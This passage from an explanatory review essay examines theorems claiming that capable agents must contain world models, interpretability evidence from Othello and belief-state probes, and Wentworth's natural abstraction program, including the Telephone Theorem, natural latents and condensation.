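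The extension to hidden states is odder because it applies even to an agent that sees nothing. Cifuentes explains that once the robot has raised an arm, it can move at random, because the goal sets no time limit and the robot will eventually have pushed the door 100 times. Only the opening move takes skill, since the robot needs to know the probability and do some arithmetic to choose it. The robot could achieve the goal without finding out that it had. Cifuentes adds that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less.

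This explanation shows how close the theorem's assumption is to its conclusion. The goals used in the proof in effect test whether an agent knows the transition probabilities, so it is hardly surprising that an agent that achieves them has this knowledge. Richens and colleagues could reply that they assume competence at all goals up to a certain depth, including these. That is mathematically fair, but developers train agents to repair software or book flights, not to have a door open at most 30 times in 100. An agent might do everything its users ask and still fail at the goals used in the proof.

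Cifuentes shows that, for agents that don't randomize, the quiz only needs to compare two simple sequences, such as the door opening r times in a row and staying shut s times in a row. The agent must then be competent at far fewer goals, and the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

### Bets and memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, March 2026) derives a set of results from an agent's performance on explicit bets and presents them as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. In a typical bet, the agent bets yes or no on whether the door will be open after two pushes. The environment carries out the two pushes whichever way the agent bets, and the agent succeeds if it was right. Regret has to be low only on average over some collection of bets, so an agent may do badly on a few.

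Let p be the probability that the door will be open. The margin m is the distance between p and one half, so the better bet wins with probability ½ + m. If the agent places the worse bet with probability w, its chance of winning falls by 2mw. Nayebi measures regret as a proportion of the best attainable chance, which gives

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

If p is 0.9, then m is 0.4, and an agent certain to make the wrong bet has a regret of 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. If p is 0.55, the same mistake gives a regret of 0.18. An agent with low average regret can therefore make few mistakes on bets with large margins but many on bets that are nearly coin tosses. For example, if average regret is 0.02 and half of the bets have margins of at least 0.25, the agent can choose wrongly on those bets at most 6 percent of the time.

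The same calculation shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot passes either a red or a green light and then reaches an unmarked door. The door will open with probability 0.9 after red and 0.1 after green, but the robot sees the same thing in both cases. If it has kept no record of the light, it must bet the same way both times, and its regret over the two cases averages 0.44 whatever mixture of bets it uses. If one tested pair in ten is like this, a robot with no record of the light has an average regret of at least about 0.044, so any agent that does better must remember the light.

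For Nayebi, a predictive model is any internal mechanism that can settle such bets. The definition is modest because a bet at even odds shows only whether a probability p is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that an agent can bet perfectly without revealing whether p is 0.6 or 0.9. To recover p, the investigator must offer the agent a choice between the original bet and lotteries with various known chances of winning. Wentworth's repair similarly requires games with different odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error in p is at most 0.15.

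The theorems also depend on which bets the agent faces. If "yes" is nearly always right, an agent that always says yes will have low regret without needing a model. The good regulator theorem has the same flaw. More generally, an agent needs to make only the distinctions that the bets test. Nayebi accepts this and takes the results to show that different tasks select for different internal structure.

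One corollary bears on the question that the AI Safety Camp team tried to answer in 2022. If the bets fall into separate blocks, then an agent with low enough regret must remember what matters for each block. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but it concerns only which facts the memory preserves, so a network that mixes them all together could still satisfy it. Nayebi also likens remembering which set of conditions is current to a basic function of emotion, without claiming that such an agent would feel anything. The main text reports no experiment, so these ideas have yet to be tested on a trained network.

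### What does it mean to contain a model?

In Richens and colleagues' theorem, an agent contains a model of its world only in the sense that an outsider can calculate one from the agent's choices. For example, an agent could consist of an enormous table listing the right opening move for every goal. An investigator could work out every transition probability from the table, although no part of it predicts anything.

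A real network could not store a table for every goal. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth n. A network with limited parameters has to compress its answers, and storing the transition probabilities and calculating from them would be an efficient way to do it. That is a plausible reason to expect a model inside the network, but it depends on the network's size and on how training works, both of which the theorems leave out by design.

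Richens and colleagues claim to have proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They add that a network's policy depends on its activations, so the activations must encode the model too. This follows, but only in the same weak sense of "encode", so an interpretability researcher still wouldn't know where to look for the model or whether a simple probe would find it.

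An auditor also wants to know about an agent's mistakes, and a procedure that recovers the true probabilities helps only a little with that. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, including its errors, if the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model. But this version of the result assumes that the agent has a model.

Real systems may not satisfy the regret assumption. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by looking at its surroundings instead of representing them. A coding agent often works this way. It runs a program to see what happens, reads the error message and tries again. The extraction procedure doesn't allow this, because the first move commits the agent before it has pushed the door even once. An agent that is good at finding things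 out could therefore be very capable and still have high regret by this measure. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn as they go in environments too complex to model in advance.

### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers who look inside networks have found some of what the theorems suggest. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a small GPT-style network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Later work showed that a linear probe could read the board state from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training data. Richens and Everitt regard this as much like a causal model.

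It is still not a world model by the 2025 definition, which requires predictions of how the state will change, not just a record of the current state. Richens and colleagues also warn that when a trained probe finds a board, it can be unclear whether the information is in the network, the probe or the two together. Intervening on the activations reduces that worry, since the network's own predictions then have to change in the right way.

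Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reported a less favourable case. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths well. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to predict the forces acting on the planets. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions should have followed Newton's law of gravitation. Instead, the forces it predicted fitted a nonsensical law, and different samples of data produced different laws.

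This doesn't contradict the theorems. Kepler could describe planetary orbits accurately without a concept of force, and a network that only has to continue orbits doesn't need one either. Richens and Everitt's result implies that it would need the causal structure if it also had to predict what happens when someone changes a planet's mass or removes the sun. Vafa and colleagues show that excellent performance on a narrow task is poor evidence of the kind of model people have in mind, as one would expect from Nayebi's results.

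The most direct evidence for predictive memory comes from research on belief states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences produced by simple random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. With three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes the points form a fractal. The researchers calculated this fractal in advance, then found a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle that reproduced it.

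This prediction could have failed, because the networks were trained only to predict the next symbol, and two histories can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. Shai and colleagues found that the activations distinguished such histories. They could therefore locate the memory inside the network rather than only infer it from behaviour. But the networks were tiny, and the researchers knew the hidden process because they had built it. Nobody has a comparable description of the process that generates human text.

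Later work found that a transformer's internal representations can differ from the beliefs of an ideal observer. An ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism processes many earlier symbols in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski and colleagues found that this constraint explains how the intermediate activations of small transformers depart from the ideal beliefs. In *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), Shai and colleagues studied worlds made of several parts. The networks tended to represent each part separately, and early in training they did so even when the parts were related and separating them made the predictions worse. These departures depend on the architecture and the stage of training, and a theorem that starts from regret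 alone includes neither.

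## How was the natural abstraction hypothesis to be tested, and was it?

If a network's internal representations depend on its architecture and stage of training, that is awkward for Wentworth's other program. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that people and machines will form much the same concepts although they are built very differently. In April 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test it, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and at least six months of his own time. He split the hypothesis into three claims and proposed a type of experiment for each:

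- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information that matters far away. To test this, researchers would simulate something realistic in fine detail and measure how large the summary has to be.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Researchers would run the same kind of simulation and see whether they recognize the summaries that come out.
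- **Convergence.** Many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. Researchers would train networks in a simulated environment whose abstractions they already know, then look for those abstractions inside the networks.

"Far away" can refer to time as well as space. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a sealed box. A litre of helium at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² atoms, and it takes over 10²³ numbers to give the position and velocity of each. Every collision magnifies any error in an observer's estimate of the velocities. If each collision made the error ten times larger, an observer who knew an atom's velocity to one part in a trillion would know almost nothing about it after a dozen collisions, and each atom collides several billion times a second.

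Collisions cannot change the total energy E, the number of atoms N or the volume V of the box. After a moment, these three numbers are all that anyone can use to predict the gas. They determine its temperature (proportional to E/N) and its pressure (2E/3V). Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, stresses that this limit on prediction is a fact about the gas and not about the observer, so it would hold for an alien or a superintelligence.

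Wentworth thought science in general was evidence for abstractability. Countless things might affect the speed of a sled on a slope, including the phase of the moon, but experimenters get a consistent speed by controlling about a dozen. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because textbooks concentrate on questions that have short answers. A commenter on the 2025 plan made a similar point about technical diagrams. Nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C. A chemist can get the right answer by simulating the molecules, but no one draws a diagram of all the interactions because it would be useless to a human reader.

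The project's ultimate goal was an algorithm that could find the abstractions in any environment and output them in a standard format. Wentworth compared it to a thermometer. He would then apply it to the real world and see whether its output included trees, cars and people. A reviewer of the announcement complained that it didn't explain what would count as success or failure. The complaint is fair, because an unrecognizable output could be the fault of either the hypothesis or the algorithm. Trying the algorithm first on systems with known abstractions, such as the gas, would help to distinguish the two.

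### A linear world

Wentworth ran the first computation the same month. In *Computing Natural Abstractions*, he generated a network of 50,000 variables scattered over a plane. Variables were linked only to their neighbours, so most pairs were far apart, as in physical space. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables that fed into it, plus random noise. He suggested picturing a solid object whose pieces push on each other while heat jostles them.

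He picked two distant patches of 109 and 129 variables and calculated the covariance matrix, a table of how each variable in one patch varied with each variable in the other. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the rank of this matrix is the number of summary variables needed to relate the two patches. For example, if one patch were related to the other only through its average, every row would be a multiple of the same row, and the rank would be one.

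Singular value decomposition, a standard method, breaks such a table into separate patterns and gives the size of each. The largest were about 599,000, 122 and 0.19, and the rest were 0.001 or smaller. Wentworth judged that at most seven of the patterns, and probably only three, were real, and that the rest came from rounding error. So about three numbers were enough to summarize all the information that one patch of over a hundred variables gave about the other.

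He then compared the first patch with a third and again found that about three numbers were enough. The two most important were nearly the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. This stability matters because a concept would be of little use if it changed with every distant thing one wanted to predict. When he enlarged a patch, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the summary did not, so the method was not just listing the boundary variables.

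Wentworth had set the strength of the links where he expected abstraction to be hardest. With weaker links, noise wiped out all information over a distance, and with stronger ones the whole network varied together. He also tried graphs in which any two variables are only a few steps apart. The summaries for these graphs had 10 or 12 variables and matched each other less reliably.

These results support abstractability in an artificial world, but not yet in the realistic simulation that Wentworth proposed. They provide no evidence about human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random graph.

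### Chaos and the Telephone Theorem

Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems such as the gas by treating them as approximately linear over small regions. He reported in his six-month update, in September 2021, that this plan had run "straight into a brick wall". A linear approximation can show how fast a small error grows at first, but it implies that the error will grow forever, which is impossible in a closed box. A chaotic system eventually returns very close to its starting point after moving far away, and what an observer can still know about it depends on that whole path. No small region contains enough information to work this out.

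Calculating the answer by brute force was also infeasible. If a chair consists of 100 small patches of wood, each with ten possible states, a complete table of their joint probabilities would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth needed a more compact way to represent abstractions, so he returned to theoretical work.

The result that excited him most was *The Telephone Theorem*, which he published in August 2021 and named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. It concerns a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each message depends on the original only through the message before it. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) measures how much the nth message reveals about the original. It can never rise from one step to the next or fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each player passes on the remaining information almost perfectly.

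Suppose the original word is either "dish" or "fish", with equal probability, and each player mistakes one for the other 5 percent of the time. The first whisper conveys about 0.71 bits of information about the original word. After ten whispers about 0.09 bits are left, and after fifty almost none. But if no player changes the number of syllables, the last player still knows how many the original word had.

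Leon Lang gave an exact statement for the case where no information is lost at a step, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. He showed that I(M₀; Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) if and only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ such that

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

and each function retains everything its message reveals about M₀. In the game, both functions could count syllables. For the proof, Lang lets fₙ(Mₙ) be P(M₀ | Mₙ), the probabilities that a listener should assign to the possible originals after hearing Mₙ. If the next message is equally informative, a listener who hears it must arrive at the same probabilities, so the probabilities themselves are the conserved quantity.

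In the gas, the messages are snapshots of all the atoms at successive moments, and f gives the energy, number of atoms and volume. The theorem also covers chains in space, such as the layers of air that carry information about a toaster's temperature to a thermometer across the room.

Information can also survive when nothing is exactly conserved. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, each with an independent error of about a centimetre, and discards the original. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. The average length changes less and less each round because the errors partly cancel. After n rounds, the error in the average has a standard deviation of √(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) centimetres, which is always below one centimetre. With only one copy per round, it would reach about ten centimetres after a hundred rounds. The averages of two successive rounds are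 almost never exactly equal, which is why Wentworth, in a later summary of the theorem, wrote that surviving information must be "approximately conserved".

### What the theorem leaves open

One reader summarized the theorem "uncharitably" as two near-truisms: to predict M₀, one needs to keep only what is relevant to M₀, and one can't go on losing information forever. The reader saw that Wentworth also wanted to replace the abstract probabilities with quantities such as temperature or length, but had no idea how to find such quantities in general. Wentworth answered that the search had at least become easier, because finding a conserved quantity means solving equations, which is often feasible, while the brute-force method required enormous sums over everything unknown.

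The most serious gap concerns abstractability. Wentworth wrote that, if his proofs held up, the claim was "now basically proven". Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, objected that abstractability requires summaries to be small, but the theorem doesn't limit their size. It holds even for a chain that preserves every detail. A gas that obeyed deterministic, reversible laws exactly would be such a chain, since each snapshot would determine all the others. In practice, chaos magnifies tiny uncertainties and outside disturbances until the details are lost, but the theorem doesn't establish this fact about gases. Wentworth later agreed that he had been overexcited and had relied on intuitions from physics.

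Chan and colleagues also pointed out that the theorem describes an infinitely long chain, while useful concepts apply at moderate distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to the machine but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this too, and said that finite distances had proved harder than he expected.

Wentworth resisted a third criticism, that the results depend on how one divides a system into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either one reveals the side. But if a physicist describes the pair by its midpoint and separation, only the midpoint reveals the side, so the information is no longer stored twice. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. One critic was not persuaded, because it is reasonable to describe a large group of particles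 by its centre of mass, which mixes variables from all over the group.

### From a near milestone to unpublished checks

In September 2021 Wentworth felt "very close to the first big milestone", a program that would take a detailed simulation and output its natural abstractions. Part of his confidence came from a second line of work, on the mathematical form of abstractions. In a gas at a fixed temperature, the probability of an arrangement of atoms is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy, T is the temperature and k is a constant, so it depends on the arrangement only through the energy. Wentworth conjectured that abstractions in general lead to distributions of this type, in which the exponent is a weighted sum of conserved quantities. If so, a program could store a few functions instead of a vast table. He later thought he had proved this, but the proof was wrong, and by early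 2023 he told Chan and colleagues that there was an 80 percent chance that the statement he had tried to prove was false.

In his first research plan, *The Plan* (December 2021), he wrote that "if the theory doesn't work in practice, then we're still confused". He expected most of the work of understanding to go into crossing the gap between theory and practice. *The Plan* (2022) records his private estimate from the time of the first plan: about three years for the core concepts and five for crossing the gap.

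The program had not materialized by the end of 2022. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to Chan and colleagues' critique, quotes Wentworth's account of two experiments that he had not written up. In one, he and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate the abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. This was a sensible test because people watching the grid readily pick out persistent shapes, such as the "gliders" that travel across it. The attempt "basically did not work". In the other, Wentworth calculated more local abstractions in an image-generating network, which worked "quite well". He also mentioned some simple checks from the summer of 2022 on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset.

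A failure in a toy world and a success in an image network would both be informative if other researchers could examine them. Without a published method or numbers, they can't tell whether the algorithm or the idea behind it was at fault in the Game of Life, or what "quite well" means for the image network.

### The complaint and the reply

Chan and colleagues called it "worrying" that nobody had run a major experiment on the hypothesis almost two years after the announcement, even though Wentworth considered it mainly empirical. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. Chan and colleagues thought that ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether different systems learn similar concepts, and were unsure that the theory had brought a major test any closer. They also criticized Wentworth's reliance on others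 to tidy up the mathematics. They were the first to fully formalize the Telephone Theorem, about a year and a half after it became public.

Chan and colleagues proposed some experiments that researchers could run immediately. In one, a program would take an image of a handwritten six and repeatedly redraw each pixel at random, using a trained model's probabilities for that pixel given the others. If a concept consists of information stored redundantly across an image, the details should change but the picture should remain a six, perhaps in the same handwriting. The prediction would fail if the six became a four or turned into noise. They warned, however, that the model might give high probability to images that look nothing like digits, in which case the outcome would reflect the model's flaws. They offered the idea as a starting point.

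Wentworth replied that he loved these ideas, but that he was trying to find the right answers quickly, not to produce an impressive and defensible proof. He ran experiments when he could learn something from them about the right answers. He thought the details he was still working out were exactly the ones where it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. He also thought academic incentives push researchers to make their work more defensible than is good for finding the truth.

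One of the critics agreed about academia but thought greater precision would have helped Wentworth reach true results faster. The critic also described the opposite danger, of always thinking about important problems without ever getting a concrete result that anyone can use. Wentworth's reply is a reasonable defence of how to spend a researcher's time in the early stages, but it is less convincing as an answer to people deciding whether to believe the hypothesis, since they can't weigh evidence he hasn't shared. It also fits poorly with his own acid test for definitions, which called for empirical as well as mathematical proof.

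### Physical systems or trained networks first

The 2025 plan describes two approaches to understanding abstraction. In the "territory-first" approach, researchers start from physical systems such as the gas and study what makes certain summaries suit them. Most of Wentworth's recent work takes this approach, including the theory of natural latents, which formalizes the idea that the same information can be recovered from many parts of a system. Wentworth lists several things still missing. The theory may identify energy, number and volume as the right variables for a gas, but it explains little about the laws that relate them, such as the one linking pressure to temperature. It also doesn't specify how a mind should represent the variables, or how to generate a realistic arrangement of atoms in a small region from the summary alone.

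In the "mind-first" approach, researchers would train several kinds of network on real-world data, ideally images or video, work out how each represents physical systems, and look for what those representations have in common. Wentworth considers this approach "much more wide open" and less well understood. He thinks singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably a necessary foundation, but that it doesn't directly explain how a network represents the structure of its environment.

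This approach changes the experiment he proposed in 2021. In that experiment, researchers would know an environment's abstractions in advance and check whether networks had learned them. Now they would examine networks partly to find out what the natural abstractions are. That may be a good way to make discoveries, but it is a weaker test of the hypothesis, because whatever the networks shared would count as natural. Researchers would need separate evidence, perhaps from physics, that it also summarizes the world well.

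One commenter on the plan doubted that human-compatibility holds for the concepts that matter most, such as love and humour. These may depend on how human minds work, so they might never be natural for an AI system with a different design. The commenter also thought Wentworth had generalized from too few examples and confused particular objects, such as one tree, with categories, such as trees in general.

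The progress he describes in the plan consists of theorems and mathematical techniques. The plan reports no realistic simulation from which an algorithm extracted small summaries, and no test of whether people recognize such summaries, so the experiments on abstractability and human-compatibility remain undone. The convergence experiment is further along, mostly because of other researchers. Shai and colleagues' work on belief states comes close to the 2021 design, since they knew in advance what the networks ought to learn. But they studied only one type of network, and convergence is a claim about many kinds of mind.

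## What do the theorems on natural latents prove?

Comparing a few trained networks can show that they share a concept, but only a proof could show that a mind nobody has built yet will share it too. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) tried to give such a proof by asking what an agent can do to guarantee that its concepts will translate into another agent's.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this difficulty famous. Two theories can agree about everything anyone could observe and still describe the world in entirely different terms. In practice, translation usually works. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what a word might mean before they hear it. But Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when translation has to work, and no number of successful translations can establish that.

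### Alice, Bob and their latents

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every possible pair of values. Each also uses a latent variable, which they don't observe, to explain why X₁ and X₂ are related. Alice's latent is Λ and Bob's is M. Alice wants to be sure that Λ is a function of M, so that anyone who knew the value of M could work out the value of Λ.

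Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ), or equivalently I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after learning X.

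A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Anyone can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about a distant one.

The main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

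For example, suppose two people in the same village keep diaries. Each records whether it rained (B) and one private detail (N₁ or N₂), so the diaries are X₁ = (B, N₁) and X₂ = (B, N₂). The three bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. B is a natural latent because you can read it from either diary alone, and the diaries are independent given B.

Now let M be any variable that makes the diaries independent. Because B can be read off X₁ and also off X₂, the information they share, given M, must include whatever M leaves uncertain about B:

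H(B | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) = 0.

So M determines B. Bob might explain both diaries by the pair (B, N₁), where N₁ is a detail irrelevant to the second diary. Alice can still recover the rain from this pair, but she can't recover N₁ from the rain.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest variable that can be determined from either observation alone. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other.

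The converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee, has a short proof. X₁ is itself a mediator, because X₂ can't reveal anything more about X₁ to someone who already knows it. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. Bob might therefore use either observation as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

This proof relies on a strange Bob, whose "concept" of what two diaries have in common is the complete text of one of them. Few minds would work that way, because it wastes memory. If Alice could assume that Bob compresses what he knows, some latents that aren't natural might also translate. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by claiming that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints". The converse shows what is needed to guarantee translation for every possible Bob, which is a demanding requirement.

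Wentworth and Lorell hope scientists could use the result to protect their concepts against future revolutions in theory. If a concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains how they are related must contain that concept's information. They also suggest why different minds might converge on the same concepts. A system with limited bandwidth has reason to keep the smallest mediator, and one that can't rely on any single input has reason to track what many inputs reveal. But this argument is intuitive, and the theorems do not prove that training produces natural latents.

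### When no natural latent exists

The diary example was simple because both writers recorded the rain perfectly. Suppose instead that X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 10 percent of the time. X₁ and X₂ share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information, but no exact natural latent exists.

Redundancy requires functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty. All four combinations of X₁ and X₂ sometimes occur, so f₁(0) and f₁(1) must each equal both f₂(0) and f₂(1). Both functions are therefore constant. A constant contains no information, so it can't explain why the bits usually match.

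Alice and Bob can then disagree about what is behind the observations with no way to settle it. Alice might treat X₁ as the real bit and X₂ as a bad copy, while Bob does the reverse. Both latents mediate perfectly and give identical predictions, but knowing Bob's leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. A third person might believe in a hidden original that both bits copy, each with a 5.3 percent chance of error. This gives the same predictions too, because two such copies disagree 10 percent of the time.

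Information theorists studied this situation long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables as the most information that one can compute with certainty from either variable alone. For the noisy copy, it is zero. Two years later Aaron Wyner defined common information as the least information about the pair that a latent can contain while making the two variables independent given the latent. The hidden original achieves this minimum, which is about 0.87 bits.

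Gács and Körner's measure is the amount of information in the largest redundant variable, and Wyner's is the amount in the smallest mediator. The mutual information, here 0.53 bits, always lies between the two. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal, as for the diaries, where each is one bit, so the gap between the two measures shows how far a pair of variables is from having a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell cite neither measure. The mathematics of the exact case is old, and their contribution is to apply it to translation between agents and to work out what happens when the conditions hold only approximately.

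### What approximation costs

For real observations, exact redundancy is almost never available. The theorem tolerates errors, and for two observations they simply add up:

H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after learning Bob's. The right side is the information that Bob's latent leaves unexplained, plus the uncertainty that each observation leaves about Alice's. The noisy copy shows that the bound can be exact. With Λ = X₁ and M = X₂, the first two terms on the right are zero and the third is 0.47, which equals the left side.

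Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin with an unknown bias that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, but someone who knew only the second batch's results would still have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

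The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias must roughly determine the majority. If we allow an error of 0.058 bits for each batch, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the majority, once the bias is known, to about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so its error is zero and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits.

The majority translates with these small errors only because it is so crude, and it isn't a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias. Knowing the majority accounts for less than one of those bits and leaves about 2.9 unexplained.

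Alice might do better with the bias rounded down to the nearest tenth, which contains about 3.3 bits. This leaves only about one bit of shared information unexplained, but each batch leaves about 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the latent, because many coins have a bias close to a boundary between tenths. If Bob's latent mediates perfectly, the theorem allows up to 0.63 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent given his. If his latent explains the batches no better than hers does, the bound rises to about 1.6 bits, nearly half of what her latent contains.

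At the other extreme, the exact bias mediates perfectly, but it has infinitely many digits and no finite batch reveals them all. Larger batches make the tenths digit easier to recover, but they also share more information about the later digits, so the trade-off remains. Wentworth and Lorell call the bias of a die an approximate natural latent between two halves of 1,000 rolls, and both halves do give nearly the same estimate. But how good a natural latent the bias is, in bits, depends on how finely one rounds it.

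Treating each roll as a separate observation gives a very weak guarantee, because the error bounds grow with the number of observations and a single roll reveals very little about the bias. Grouping the rolls into halves gives a much better one.

### Which of the earlier objections do the theorems answer?

When Chan, Lang and Jenner criticized the program in 2023, Wentworth had only sketched proofs of his claims about latents that make parts of a system independent. The 2025 theorems have full proofs. They also answer most of the complaint that the Telephone Theorem applies only in the limit of infinite distance, since Alice and Bob's observations can be any distance apart and the errors have definite values. Chan and colleagues also asked whether the world has separate levels of abstraction or whether the levels blend together. The theorems don't address this, because they apply to one choice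 of observations at a time.

Like the Telephone Theorem, the new theorems set no limit on the size of a summary. If X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, the whole of X₁ is a natural latent, however large it is.

The objection that the results depend on how one divides a system into variables is also valid, and the theorem explicitly assumes that Alice and Bob agree on a division. The diaries contain three bits in all, the rain (B) and two private details (N₁ and N₂). If Bob divides the same three bits into Y₁ = B and Y₂ = (N₁, N₂), then Y₁ and Y₂ are independent, so a constant mediates between them. Rain is then no longer a natural latent, even though the village itself hasn't changed.

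Wentworth appeals to the locality of physics, but minds can still describe each patch of space and time in their own way. The theorem supports his claim that this does no harm, since rewriting the first diary in French or in code doesn't change what anyone could learn from it. One of the critics answered that many small changes to the descriptions of overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to one that mixes variables from across the system. It is then unclear which redescriptions are harmless.

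The third objection was that information theory leaves out how a mind represents its abstractions. Chan and colleagues took an example from cryptography, a one-way permutation, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores an encrypted version of Alice's latent, the two contain the same information, so hers is a function of his in the theorem's sense, but in practice she could never read his version. People who hope that an AI system will share human concepts mean that someone could find those concepts in it with reasonable effort.

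Wentworth fully accepted this criticism in 2023 and said it had become the main focus of his work. The 2025 theorems don't resolve it. Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only "in principle", and the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents, which is hard.

A related difficulty is that the theorems specify only what information a natural latent carries, not which variables express it. Any two patches of a gear reveal its speed and temperature. Speed and temperature together are a natural latent, but so is any scrambled version from which one can recover both numbers, and the theorems don't single out the two quantities an engineer would name.

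Everyday objects raise a different problem. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" fails the redundancy condition if each atom is an observation. A weaker condition requires only that the latent can be determined when any one observation is left out. This is too lenient, since you can remove far more than one atom from a dog and still recognize it. One of the theory's developers agreed in an online discussion that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions. The right condition might be that most small random samples of the atoms are enough to identify the animal, but the obvious formalization has counterexamples.

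### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is the main rival account of when two minds will have matching concepts. It starts from the effort of looking things up. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory by imagining clerks at an information desk who answer questions from a shelf of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged for any of them, and the only goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched.

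If each notebook covers one question, the clerk will often fetch the same material twice. Notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics, for example, would both have to explain differential equations. It is better to put that explanation in a third notebook tagged with both subjects. Good filing therefore separates what several answers share from what is particular to each. Ordinary compression gives no incentive to do this, because it minimizes only total length, and the result may be unreadable.

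In the mathematical version, the questions become given variables X₁, X₂, …, and each notebook becomes a latent variable tagged with the givens it helps to reconstruct. Each request is scored by the entropy of all the latents the clerk fetches, not counting what the more widely shared ones already reveal. This score can never be less than the joint entropy of the givens requested. If the score equals this minimum for every request, the latents form a perfect condensation.

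A third diary shows what condensation adds. Suppose each writer records the rain, B, and a private detail, Nᵢ, but the first two live on the same street and also record whether the power failed there, C. All the bits are fair and independent, so X₁ = (B, C, N₁), X₂ = (B, C, N₂) and X₃ = (B, N₃). These diaries have no exact natural latent. The third diary contains no information about the power cut, so a natural latent over all three could contain only the rain, and the rain doesn't explain why the first two agree about the power.

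A perfect condensation does exist. The clerk files the rain under all three diaries, the power cut under the first two, and each private detail under its own diary. Answering a request for the first two diaries then takes four bits, the minimum. If each diary were stored separately in full, it would take six.

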